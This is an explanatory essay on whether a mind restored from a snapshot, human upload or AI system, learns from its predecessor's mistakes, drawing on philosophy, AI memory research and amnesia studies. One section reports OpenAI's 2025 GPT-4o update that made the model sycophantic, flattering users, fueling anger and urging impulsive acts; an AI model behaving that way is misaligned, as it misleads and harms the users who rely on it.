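# Does a Restored Mind Learn from Its Previous Version's Mistakes?

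## The claim that a restored self learns from its predecessor

If someone could save a copy of a mind, they could start the copy after the original was destroyed. The usual candidates for this are uploaded people, whose brains a computer would simulate, and AI systems, which are already software. People sometimes expect the restored mind to be wiser because it will learn from what happened to the one that was lost. Nobody can upload a person yet, so for human minds this expectation rests on thought experiments and psychological research on memory.

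The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a case of this kind in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026). Shriya and Alaleh are AI persons with robot bodies, and Schwitzgebel stipulates that they are conscious and think and feel much as humans do. Each pays for an expensive yearly backup of her personality, values, skills, habits and memories. In August Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya, started from the March backup, arrives in a new body. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has no direct memories of the months in between, though Alaleh tells her the main events and some of the details. She also has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her to Mario in the video game, who "dies" by losing his progress and going back to a save point.

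The March backup is a *snapshot*, a complete saved state of a mind at one moment, from which the mind can be restarted. The Shriya who jumped is the *predecessor*, the mind that ran before the restoration and made the mistake, if there was one (Schwitzgebel doesn't say what caused the accident). The Shriya who wakes in August is the *restored self*. The *gap* is everything the predecessor lived through after the snapshot, none of which the snapshot contains. Shriya's gap includes the knitting lessons, the fatal jump, and any promises she made or crimes she committed in those months. Schwitzgebel asks whether she should answer for those promises and crimes.

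The hopeful view that a restored mind learns from its predecessor is older than the current interest in AI. In *Scar*, an episode of SYFY's *Battlestar Galactica* that aired on February 3, 2006, a character called Sharon explains why an enemy would resurrect its fighter craft, which have simple minds of their own. "Death then becomes a learning experience," she says in a line quoted by TV Obsessive. She points out that a pilot takes months to train and that the pilot's experience and skill are lost at death, so you would bring the pilot back in a new body if you could.

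Sharon's speech conflates two ideas. The first is that resurrection saves the pilot's training, which requires only a snapshot taken after the training. The second is that the pilot gains something from the death itself, which also requires some information from the last flight to survive. Shriya's March snapshot gives her the first benefit but not the second. Steven Marlow, a reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, was more pessimistic. He thought a reset digital mind could, at least for a while, keep making the mistakes that ended it. He had in mind a *Star Trek* episode in which a crew caught in a time loop slowly works out what is happening as information from earlier loops leaks into later ones. Most of the problem is working out what information, if any, reaches the restored mind.

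### Restoring, copying and building a successor

Restoring a mind means starting it from a snapshot after its predecessor has stopped. Schwitzgebel considers a different arrangement in an excerpt from a later draft paper, *New in Draft*. Shriya buys a second body while the original is still in good order and installs the backup at once. Two Shriyas then exist at the same time, and they soon diverge. One might work as a scientist while the other stays at home with a newborn. If the scientist makes a mistake at the laboratory, the Shriya at home did not make it and was not restored after it. Like a twin sister, she may or may not hear about it.

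In both arrangements, though, a mind started from the March snapshot has the same contents when it wakes, whether that is in March or in August. If it wakes in August, it also has a predecessor whose life is over and whose mistakes other people may know about.

A *later version*, unlike a restored self, is a new AI model that a developer builds after an older one, possibly training it on the older one's outputs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, listed among the month's releases in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), is a later version of the Claude Fable models before it. Such a model can learn about earlier models through training, as it learns about anything else. A model's knowledge begins to go out of date when its training ends, and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) studies further training on newer material as a remedy. That material could include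 published accounts of an older model's failures. A new model can therefore avoid those failures because of additional training, without anyone having restored the older model.

It isn't settled what "I" should refer to when an AI system uses it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five different answers, including the model's weights, a single running instance, and the whole family of checkpoints and successors. If "I" means the whole family, an old model that made a mistake and a new one that doesn't are one self that has improved. That may be a reasonable way to talk about a series of products, but it leaves open whether the new model learned from the old one or the developer just built a better model.

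### Three things a mishap can leave behind

Suppose you take a pan out of the oven, set it on the stove, and a minute later grab the bare handle. Afterwards you may remember who was in the kitchen and how much it hurt. This is *event memory* (psychologists call it episodic memory), the memory of a particular episode as something that happened to you. You may also know that a metal handle stays hot long after the pan leaves the oven. This is factual knowledge, which you could have got from a cookbook. And you may now reach for the oven glove without thinking. This is a *learned disposition*, meaning a habit, skill, fear or tendency that experience leaves behind and that can work without any event memory.

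A single burn can produce an event memory, factual knowledge and a learned disposition, so ordinary talk of "learning from experience" rarely separates them. They are separate in Shriya's case. She has no event memory of the gap, but she gains factual knowledge about it when Alaleh tells her what happened. She has also lost a learned disposition, her knitting, and Alaleh's telling her that she once knew how to knit doesn't bring it back.

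A *lesson* here is whatever a mind retains from a mistake that makes the same mistake less likely. It can take any form, such as the habit of wearing a glove, or the knowledge that handles get hot if that keeps your hand off them. A vivid memory of the burn is not a lesson if it leaves you just as careless as before.

### Weights, context and records

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a large network of simple units joined by connections. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, each connection has a number, called a *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them until the network responds to its inputs in useful ways. This adjustment stops when the developer releases the model.

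The *context* is the text that a model receives while it works: the question, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. It can be very long. Meta's small model Muse Ember accepts a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to ETV Bharat. The model produces its answer by running this text through its weights, which doesn't change them. So if a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was wrong, the complaint becomes part of the context and may well improve the next answer, but the weights stay the same. Developers have reasons not to let every user's feedback change the weights. If they did, according to Transformer, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training.

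What a model learns from a conversation is a temporary effect of the text in the prompt and disappears when the context closes, according to *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026). Software can save the intermediate results that a model computes while reading, but the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that these usually serve only the current or cached session unless someone deliberately stores them elsewhere.

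A chatbot that greets a returning user by name normally relies on *records*, descriptions of what happened that stay outside the mind until it reads them. According to Transformer, Claude's memory of its users is a separate database that the system can consult like an attached file. The article compares Claude to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Most working AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) keep their memory this way, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the practical reasons: information in weights is hard to inspect or delete, and it takes a lot of resources to update.

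*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents the state from which a model answers as a pair, M = (θ, m), where θ is the weights and m is whatever the model has computed from reading some history H and still holds. In an ordinary conversation, the state is (θ₀, m), where θ₀ is the original weights. If a training procedure U writes the same history into the weights instead, and the context is then empty, the state is (θ_H, ∅), with θ_H = U(θ₀, H).

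They then compared the two on identical histories, which used invented words so that the models could not already know the answers. To find the "brindlex" of 42 and 27, for instance, a model had to work out the operation from examples. When the task was to recall a stated fact, all four models scored 100 per cent with the history in context, but none scored above 5 per cent with it in the weights alone, even after twenty rounds of updating. On a harder task, where a model had to compare two numbers and then choose between adding and subtracting, every model did best with the history in both places. These were small models doing artificial exercises, but the results show that the same experience can produce quite different abilities depending on whether it is stored in context, in the weights or in both.

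It follows that a complete snapshot of a working AI system has to include both members of the pair. Restarting from the saved weights alone gives the model as its developer released it, with nothing from any conversation since. David Chalmers draws a similar distinction in his taxonomy, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises. The *model* is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define, and it stays the same during a conversation, while an *instance*, the model as it runs, changes. Records complicate this because they can survive the loss of an instance without having been in any snapshot.

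Researchers are working on ways around the fixed weights. *Cortex* (2026) presents a separate training step that moves the content of a context into newly added weights. A frozen copy of the model reads the context, and a second copy learns to give the same responses without it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a system that adjusts small add-on weights during a task. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on an experimental model that edits its own weights, which its makers tested by giving it a damaged version to repair. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that memory trained into weights works well for recent material but fades as facts age, and that the model can't detect when it never learned a fact. All of these methods need additional systems that an ordinary conversation doesn't include.

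### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that a restored self learns from its predecessor's mistake can be put as an argument.

1. The predecessor learned something from the mistake.
2. The lesson reaches the restored self.
3. The lesson arrives in a form that guides action.
4. The restored self recognises the next occasion as one where the lesson applies.

Therefore the restored self is less likely to repeat the mistake than it would have been without the lesson.

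To see what the premises require, suppose that Shriya caused her own accident by misjudging her height and opening the parachute too late. For the predecessor to have learned from this, something in her must have changed after the error and because of it. She would have had little time to change if the mistake killed her within seconds, but plenty if she made it in June and lived to regret it until August. Investigators might also work out from the wreckage what went wrong, but then they would have learned the lesson before Shriya did.

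A restored self can get its predecessor's lesson from the snapshot, if the snapshot was taken after the predecessor learned it. It can also get the lesson from outside, for example when Alaleh explains it or when the restored self reads a record. In an AI system, the weights, a saved context or stored records could carry the lesson, but each does so only if it was saved and the restarted system receives it.

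The lesson must also guide action. A restored Shriya might be able to recite that her predecessor opened the parachute too late and still judge height just as poorly. She needs either a changed disposition or knowledge that she will act on in the few seconds available. People who evaluate AI agents face the same difficulty. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* observes that standard retrieval measures show whether the system found the right document, but not whether the agent then used it correctly.

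Recognition concerns the next occasion, which never exactly repeats the last. The aircraft or the light may be different, or the dangerous activity may now be hang-gliding. A lesson tied too closely to the details of the August jump won't come to mind, while one that is too broad, such as staying away from heights, will come to mind constantly and keep Shriya from many things that were never dangerous. So the restored self needs some grasp of which features of the old situation made the action a mistake, and it has to notice them when they recur.

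### Avoiding the mistake and having the memory

The argument concerns whether the restored self avoids the mistake. Whether *memory transfer* occurred is a separate question. Memory transfer means passing a lesson or event memory from one mind or body to another by copying or moving its physical or computational basis, not by describing it. The restored self's behavior doesn't settle whether this happened. A skydiver who opened her parachute late before being restored might open it in time afterward even if the memory didn't transfer, or open it late again even if it did.

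Whether the restored Shriya opens her parachute in time does not reliably show whether she has her predecessor's memory. She may open it in time because Alaleh warned her, because an instructor was shouting at her, or because she usually judges heights correctly and her mistake in August was bad luck. She may also open it late even if she has all of her predecessor's memory, just as people who remember burning themselves on a pan sometimes pick up the next one by the handle. A warning from Alaleh that works is a success if the aim is to keep Shriya alive, but it gives no reason to think that any memory was copied, because Shriya received it as a description.

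## When the snapshot was taken before the mistake

Shriya's March backup contains nothing from August. A more recent backup would have preserved more of her summer, but it might still have contained no lesson from the accident. Suppose, as before, that she misjudged her height and opened her parachute too late, and that her backup service could back her up at any moment. The table lists the events at the end of her life, with invented times.

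| Time | Event | What a snapshot at that moment would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Shriya decides to jump at the weekend | The decision, and the confidence behind it |
| Saturday, 10:14:00 | She should open the parachute but thinks she is still high | The misjudgment, which feels to her like a correct judgment |
| Saturday, 10:14:06 | She sees how close the ground is and pulls the cord | The misjudgment and her discovery of it |
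| Saturday, 10:14:08 | She hits the ground | Nothing, because no working mind is left to save |

The latest snapshot always comes from a mind that is still running, so there is always a gap between the snapshot and the crash. Daily snapshots would limit the gap to a day and hourly ones to an hour, but no schedule can remove it, because that would require a snapshot of a mind already destroyed. In practice the gap is a little longer than the schedule suggests, because the copy takes time to make and has to reach storage that survives the crash.

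However, the restored Shriya needs only the lesson, not the impact. Let L be the time when the predecessor learns the lesson, D the time of her destruction and S the time of the snapshot. The snapshot carries the lesson only if L ≤ S < D. If the service takes snapshots at a regular interval Δ, and the mistake is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle, the chance that a snapshot lands in this window is (D − L)/Δ, or 1 if the window is longer than the interval. Shriya has two seconds between seeing the ground and hitting it, so with hourly snapshots her chance is 1 in 1,800. If she had regretted a slower mistake for two months before she died, a yearly snapshot would have had a 1 in 6 chance of recording the regret.

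An instantly fatal mistake leaves no window for a backup between discovering the error and dying. If Shriya never looks down, she never discovers her error, so saving her more often wouldn't help. Other people may still learn from the accident, and her skydiving club can change its rules, but Shriya herself learns only from the mistakes she survives, including any close calls before March, which are in the backup.

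### Errors that the snapshot does contain

Suppose the service saves Shriya on Friday, after she has decided to jump but before she does. The restored Shriya wakes up still intending to jump. Her snapshot contains the fatal decision but not the result that showed it was a bad one, so to her it still seems like an ordinary weekend plan. An older snapshot, from before she had thought of jumping, might be safer because she would have to reach the decision again and might not, but it would preserve less of her life.

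Schwitzgebel suggests in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that Shriya may have been so willing to parachute despite the risks because she had a backup. The Shriya restored from the March snapshot would have the same reason, and it might even be stronger, since she wakes in August with fresh proof that the backup works.

A false belief can be harder to get rid of. Suppose that in January a faulty instruction sheet taught Shriya that a parachute needs half the height it really needs. For months she happened to open hers early, so the belief did no harm, and investigators found the error only after her death. Every snapshot since January contains the belief, and she is certain of it. These snapshots include the mistake of accepting the sheet but not the lesson, because nobody had discovered the error yet. Restoring her from a December snapshot would remove the belief, but it would also remove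 the following months of her life. She would never have heard of the sheet and would believe it just as readily if she were given it again. Telling her that the sheet was wrong would avoid both problems.

### Why the same choice tends to recur

A restored self's choices depend on the state it wakes in, the circumstances it meets and possibly chance. The snapshot fixes the state, so if the circumstances are also the same and chance plays no part, the restored self must make the same choice as its previous version.

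In the science-fiction story *The Redaction Machine*, psychologists build a research method on this principle. The machines of the title return a person's body, brain included, to its exact physical condition at a chosen earlier moment. Researchers no longer need large groups to average out the differences between people. They can have one person play a rigged game twenty times at twenty room temperatures, resetting the player before each game, and attribute any change in the player's reaction to the temperature. (If brains are partly random, they would need several games at each temperature.)

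Jane, the heroine, uses a machine to start again as a young woman each time she grows old. She looks into her earlier lives and finds that every previous Jane took work that paid the bills, such as marketing or pharmacy, and none seriously pursued her interest in philosophy. The latest Jane does take up philosophy. Her circumstances have changed, because her predecessor left her enough money to afford the risk, and she has new information, because she has read about what the others did. Chance could also have broken the pattern if an earlier Jane had met a persuasive philosopher.

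### Repeated questions in amnesia

Nobody can reset a person, so the human evidence has to come from people who lose their recent past in some other way. In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops forming lasting memories for up to a day while remaining awake and alert. Koo, Kim and Nam's *Repetitive Questioning and Writing in a Patient with Transient Global Amnesia* describes a 52-year-old woman who kept asking why she was in the emergency room and what the date was, although her husband had given her the right answers. She had also been writing repeatedly about the date her symptoms began, her younger sister's marriage, and her children's school and grades. She recovered after about six hours. The next day the doctors had her write the same content again for comparison. Her handwriting had been more cursive during the attack, but she had made no spelling or grammar mistakes.

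Doctors have known this pattern for decades. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* opens with Mr. H., a 55-year-old schoolteacher who in 1957 excused himself from his wife and daughter in a department store. About 35 minutes later he was bewildered, and his daughter, a physician, noticed that he kept asking where he was and where he was going. By the next day his memory was normal except for a gap covering the hours of confusion.

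During an attack, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, according to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*. The woman in the emergency room therefore kept facing the same puzzling situation with the same worries and no memory of the answer she had just heard, so it isn't surprising that she asked the same question again.

In *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia*, El Otmani, Barbeau and colleagues (2026) tested 20 patients within a day of the start of an attack and compared them with 20 healthy people. Each participant looked at a photograph of a famous event, rolled a die, used a tape measure and smelled two odors. When the researchers asked four minutes later what had happened, the patients did far worse than the healthy group. In another test, participants had a minute to name as many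 animals as they could. The attack didn't measurably reduce the number of correct answers, but the patients had trouble keeping track of the animals they had already named and repeated themselves more.

Unlike a restored self, these patients aren't returned to an earlier state. They were more anxious during an attack than they were later, and they had trouble recalling facts about September 11 that they had learned long before. *Transient Global Amnesia* (Sealy, Tiller and Johnson, 2022) reports that patients also believe something is wrong with them. The restored Shriya might wake up calm, with everything up to March intact. She can form new memories, so she needs to ask the date only once. A restored self repeats its predecessor's choice because it starts from the same place, not because it can't retain an answer, as the patient can't. The patient's question is also sensible each time she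 asks it, so repeating it isn't a mistake.

Patients resemble restored selves more closely after the attack. They can learn again but, according to the Merck Manuals, may never recover their memory of the episode. If a patient made a mistake during those hours, it would be odd to expect her to have learned from it by the next day unless somebody told her about it.

### A test with identical inputs

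Software is different, because a developer can restart an AI model with exactly the same weights and context. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The lab set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero, so that the model always took the token it rated most probable. In theory, all 1,000 answers should have been identical.

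The lab got 80 different answers across 1,000 responses, and the most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The answers differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and every later token depends on the ones before it. After the lab rewrote the calculations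 so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

So for this model, the same state in the same circumstances did produce the same answer. The apparent randomness came from changes in how busy the server was, which the user couldn't see.

This variation doesn't necessarily help a restored system avoid a mistake. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were right, because Queens is part of New York City. Equally, 80 differently worded answers could all have contained the same false claim. The lab compared the wording and didn't count errors. A small early difference could matter more in a long task, where it might lead a system to take different steps, but those steps could be worse.

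Most services accept the variation because removing it slows them down. In one of the lab's trials, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved repeatable method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version. That version also lets users fix the *seed*, the number from which software generates its random choices, so that an answer repeats even when the temperature is above zero. An AI system's snapshot can therefore include the seed, so that a restart repeats the same random choices unless the seed is changed.

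### How often a restored self avoids the mistake anyway

A restored self may avoid the mistake by chance or because circumstances have changed, without having learned anything. Let p be the probability that it makes the mistake on any one occasion. If it has not learned the lesson and the occasions are independent, it avoids the mistake three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. This is 0.001 for p = 0.9. For p = 0.2 it is 0.512, so slightly more than half of such restored selves would avoid the mistake all three times and appear to have learned from it.

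Repeated restoration can look like learning too. Suppose a mind has probability p of making a fatal mistake on each attempt, and someone restarts it from the same snapshot after every death. It will need an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to survive the dangerous occasion once. If p = 0.9, that means ten attempts, nine of them fatal. An observer might conclude that the tenth restored self had understood the danger, although it started from the same state as the first.

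The formula holds only if the results on the three occasions are independent. The Feynman test gives a reason to doubt that they are. If a mind always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and the three occasions are identical, then the first result determines the other two. The probability of avoiding the mistake all three times is then 1 − p, which is 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 0.8 for p = 0.2. Real occasions are similar but not identical, so the true probability will usually lie between (1 − p)³ and 1 − p.

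One accident is weak evidence of the size of p. Suppose Shriya had made fifty safe jumps before the one that killed her. If her chance of a fatal misjudgment had been 0.2 on each jump, she would have had about 1 chance in 70,000 of surviving all fifty. If it had been 0.02, her chance of surviving them would have been better than 1 in 3. So the fatal misjudgment was probably a rare lapse, and the restored Shriya will very probably land safely next time even if she never hears what happened. Learning about a mistake helps most when the mistake was a natural result of how the person thinks.

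### Choosing which days to keep

In *The Redaction Machine*, Jane's great-great-granddaughter Susan believes that she has a limited number of days to live and wants them all to be good. Each night she decides whether the day was worth keeping. If it wasn't, she sleeps in a small machine at home that returns her body to its condition the night before. She was born 75 years ago but is physically 25, and since leaving school she has kept fewer than one day in five.

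When Susan comes to stay with Jane, she has lost her job, her savings and her home. The next day is miserable, so she erases it that night, and she does the same for many nights after that. To her it is always the day after she arrived. She asks Jane for drinking money in almost the same words each time. For twenty days she is pleased that Jane happens to have her favorite cereal, which Jane bought because Susan had told her she liked it. Jane tries to talk her out of using the machine but has run out of arguments by the second week.

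Susan decided years before any of this happened that no miserable day is worth keeping, so every version of her that wakes up already has that rule. The miserable days might persuade her to drop it, but she erases them. Each night she thinks she is making a new decision about a single bad day, because she can't remember having made it a hundred times before. In one respect she is worse off than the woman with amnesia, whose amnesia passed by itself.

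Jane remembers every day, but this doesn't make her better. She loses her temper and shouts at Susan, who has forgotten by morning. Finding that her outbursts have no consequences, Jane grows harsher and eventually becomes violent. The police find out because the law requires every machine to scan a person's body before resetting it, and the scans go to a central database. The database keeps a record of Susan's injuries after the reset has erased them from her body and memory.

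Jane goes to prison and gets out early on condition that she doesn't erase the sentence. Every later Jane starts from a moment a few days after her release, and they keep choosing that moment for thousands of years after the requirement ends. Each of them remembers prison and keeps whatever it taught her. Then a solar flare upsets a machine's calibration, and it goes back some months too far. The Jane who wakes up last remembers sitting in a police interview room, about to confess. She remembers hurting Susan and feels sick with guilt, but she hasn't served the sentence. If the machine had gone back a few months further, to before Susan's visit, she would have felt no guilt because she wouldn't yet have hurt Susan.

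Which of Jane's lessons survive depends on the moment she is restored to, even when the predecessor lives through her mistake. Earlier in the story, Jane slips on icy porch stairs at 64 and hits her head on a stone flower pot. She is still alive when the doctors use a machine to take away the last few hours. This cures the head injury, but it also removes anything she had learned about the stairs.

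### When restoring removes the fault

Sometimes a mistake comes from a disposition the predecessor acquired after the snapshot. Restoration removes that disposition, so the restored self avoids the mistake. Schwitzgebel imagines a restored Shriya who falls into an unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that another Shriya, started from an earlier save point, will find a happier way forward. The new Shriya would wake up without the depression but wouldn't know what had caused it, and it could return if the cause lay in her circumstances or in the temperament she already had at the save point.

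OpenAI reversed a change of this kind in ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The model had acquired this tendency in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

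The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The new instructions gave the faulty model a little of what the company had learned, as text in its context. Restoring the old weights conveyed none of it, because they dated from before the update and would have been the same even if nobody had noticed the problem.

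The learning took place at OpenAI. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI now says the decision was wrong. It promised to add such tests, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to testers' impressions and try some models on volunteers first. These are all changes to how people at the company work. In an earlier, shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and system prompts, but that work was still to be done when users were already talking to the restored version.

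Going back also kept whatever faults the older version already had. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the company described the restored version only as "more balanced". If OpenAI had trained that version again with the same mixture of reward signals, it would presumably have become as sycophantic as the withdrawn update. Nothing in the restored model would have prevented this, so OpenAI had to rely on its new tests.

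## Remembering a mistake and having learned to avoid it

A snapshot from before a mistake contains neither a memory of the mistake nor any habit or fear that it caused. Healthy people usually come away from a mistake with both, so it is hard to tell which one prevents a repeat. Some brain injuries separate the two. People with lasting *amnesia* form few or no new memories of events, but they often keep their intelligence and can still learn some things.

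*Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) retells a famous case that the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported in 1911. He hid a pin in his palm and shook hands with a woman who had amnesia. The next day she had no conscious memory of the pinprick, but she had still learned from it and refused to shake his hand. One refusal by one patient doesn't show how broadly she would have applied what she learned. She might have refused every doctor's hand from then on, or she might have shaken Claparède's other hand.

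A later experiment tested the same ability more carefully in Boswell, another patient with profound amnesia. He met people who were secretly working with the researchers and played a "good", "neutral" or "bad" character. A week later, the researchers showed him pairs of photographs, one of someone he had met and one of a stranger, and asked which person he would like better. He remembered none of the people he had met, but he chose the good character almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and almost never chose the bad one.

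### Fear without facts and facts without fear

Claparède's patient avoided the hand without knowing why. In *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (1995), Bechara, Tranel and colleagues also looked for the opposite pattern. They used *conditioning*, which repeatedly pairs a harmless sight or sound with something that provokes a bodily reaction by itself, such as a sudden loud noise. After enough pairings, the harmless signal alone produces a reaction, such as slight sweating. The researchers also checked whether each patient knew which signals had come with the stimulus that provoked the reaction.

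One patient had damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotional reactions. This patient learned the facts but never developed the bodily reaction to the signals. A second patient had damage on both sides to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of facts and events. This patient developed the reaction but did not learn the facts. A third patient, with damage to both structures, did neither.

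If the researchers had tested only the second patient, facts might have seemed harder to learn than fears. The first patient's results rule that out, because that patient found the facts easier. There was only one patient of each kind, but LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues (1995) found something similar in a group of people who had had surgery to remove part of the temporal lobe on one side, the region that contains the amygdala. They acquired conditioned reactions less well than healthy people did.

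A conditioned reaction, such as sweating at a signal, doesn't by itself make anyone avoid the signal, so it isn't yet a lesson. A skydiver who survived a late parachute opening might tense up at a certain height on her next jump without knowing why. She might open her parachute earlier because she can't bear to wait, or she might just be more frightened.

### When a wrong guess leaves a trace

What a person retains from a mistake can also make them more likely to repeat it. In 1994 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared people with severe memory impairments to healthy young and older adults. Each participant learned words in two ways, according to *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022).

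1. In the *errorful* condition, the participant saw the beginning of a word, such as "BR", and guessed what the word was. The guess was often wrong. It might be "BRICK" when the right answer was "BREAD".
2. In the *errorless* condition, the participant saw "BR" and immediately got the right answer, "BREAD", so there was no need to guess.
3. After learning, the participant saw the beginnings again and had to produce the right words. Learning and testing went on over several rounds.

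All three groups did better after errorless learning, but the people with memory impairments gained the most. Baddeley and Wilson attributed this to the patients' difficulty eliminating their own errors. A healthy person who sees "BR" again may think of "BRICK" first, remember having said it and been wrong, and try something else. A person with amnesia also thinks of "BRICK", but has no event memory that marks it as an error.

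Hebbian learning is the idea that connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* uses it to explain why a response becomes more likely each time it follows the same prompt, even when the response is wrong.

A simplified model with invented numbers makes the effect easier to see. Suppose "BRICK" and "BREAD" are the only candidates, each starts with a strength of 1, and each gains 1 whenever the person produces it. The chance of saying a word is its share of the total strength. After *g* wrong guesses and *c* productions of the right word, the chance of the error is

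P(error) = (1 + g) / (2 + g + c).

The chance of answering "BRICK" starts at 1/2. From there, a single uncorrected guess of "BRICK" raises it to 2/3, while three errorless rounds lower it to 1/5. After three rounds in which the person guesses "BRICK" and then copies out "BREAD", it is still 1/2, because the three corrections have only cancelled out the three guesses. The formula doesn't apply to someone who remembers that "BRICK" was wrong, because they can reject it however strong it has become.

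A snapshot taken just after Shriya guessed "BRICK" would preserve this slightly stronger tendency, and the restored Shriya would have nothing to counteract it until somebody told her the right answer.

Studies of Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1, usually in people who drink heavily, fit this account. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) reviews an experiment in which nine patients learned to keep a stylus on a target on a spinning turntable. They learned this fully, but they improved less than healthy people at finding their way through a maze. Two other studies also found weaker learning in mazes. One research team suggested that patients learn best when a task leaves them little choice of response. In a maze, patients have to guess and may later repeat their wrong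 turns, whereas on the turntable they can always see where the stylus should be.

### Disputes over errorless learning

Healthy participants gained from errorless learning, which they should not have if event memory fully protected them from their wrong guesses. Event memory may protect people only partly, or guessing may hinder learning in other ways, such as by taking up attention. The comparison is also less clean because even careful errorless training usually leaves some errors. According to Gopi and colleagues, some researchers think "error-reducing" would be a better description.

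*Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* cites reports that trial and error produces stronger and longer-lasting learning than errorless training in people in their twenties and in people with early-stage dementia. This suggests that the effect of an error depends on how much memory the learner has left. Someone with mild memory loss may still remember enough of the correction to benefit from it. *Designing Serious Computer Games for People With Moderate and Advanced Dementia* recommends errorless methods for a more impaired group, who may remember an error without remembering that it was wrong, but it notes that the debate continues.

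Researchers also disagree about which kind of memory these methods use. Many assume that errorless training works through unconscious learning, which amnesia largely spares. A related method, *vanishing cues*, begins with the whole word and removes one letter at a time as the patient succeeds. In the first study, patients learned computer terms better this way than by guessing and being corrected. Hunkin and Parkin later found no such advantage. They suggested that their task required conscious memory and that a method designed for unconscious learning therefore couldn't help.

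A more basic objection is that amnesia may change how fast a single memory system learns, rather than destroy one system and leave another intact. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes this alternative. If each experience changes the system only slightly, a person can't store a one-off event but can still improve a skill over hundreds of attempts. This would explain slow improvement through practice well, but it is harder to reconcile with Claparède's patient, who learned from one pinprick, unless pain is an exception.

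Amnesia doesn't always prevent a person from correcting an error, either. *Remembering and feeling*, a set of slides by Turnbull (2018), describes JL, a 38-year-old man with profound amnesia who had 72 sessions of psychotherapy. In the fifth session, he insisted that a new bridge in Dublin was only for pedestrians. The therapist had driven over it, and JL joked that he would pay a million euros if the therapist could do that. In the eleventh session, he said he had gone to look at the bridge and admitted he was wrong. Something from the argument apparently lasted for six weeks, perhaps because he felt strongly about it. It is hard to know how much this was due to emotion, a surviving memory of the event or a reminder between sessions.

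### Habits learned without awareness

A disposition can also build up through practice, without a painful event. *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) describes a study of two men, E.P. and G.P., who had severe amnesia after extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus. The men saw pairs of objects and had to choose one from each pair. The same object in each pair was always correct, so they could learn by trial and error.

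The men improved over many weeks without being aware of what they were learning. By the end, one chose correctly 95 per cent of the time and the other 100 per cent, according to UCSD, where the researchers worked. When asked how he knew which object to pick, one of the men pointed to his head and said, "It's here, and somehow or another the hand goes for it." Larry Squire, one of the researchers, had thought they were unlikely to learn so well, because he expected people to rely on conscious memory even when it was badly damaged.

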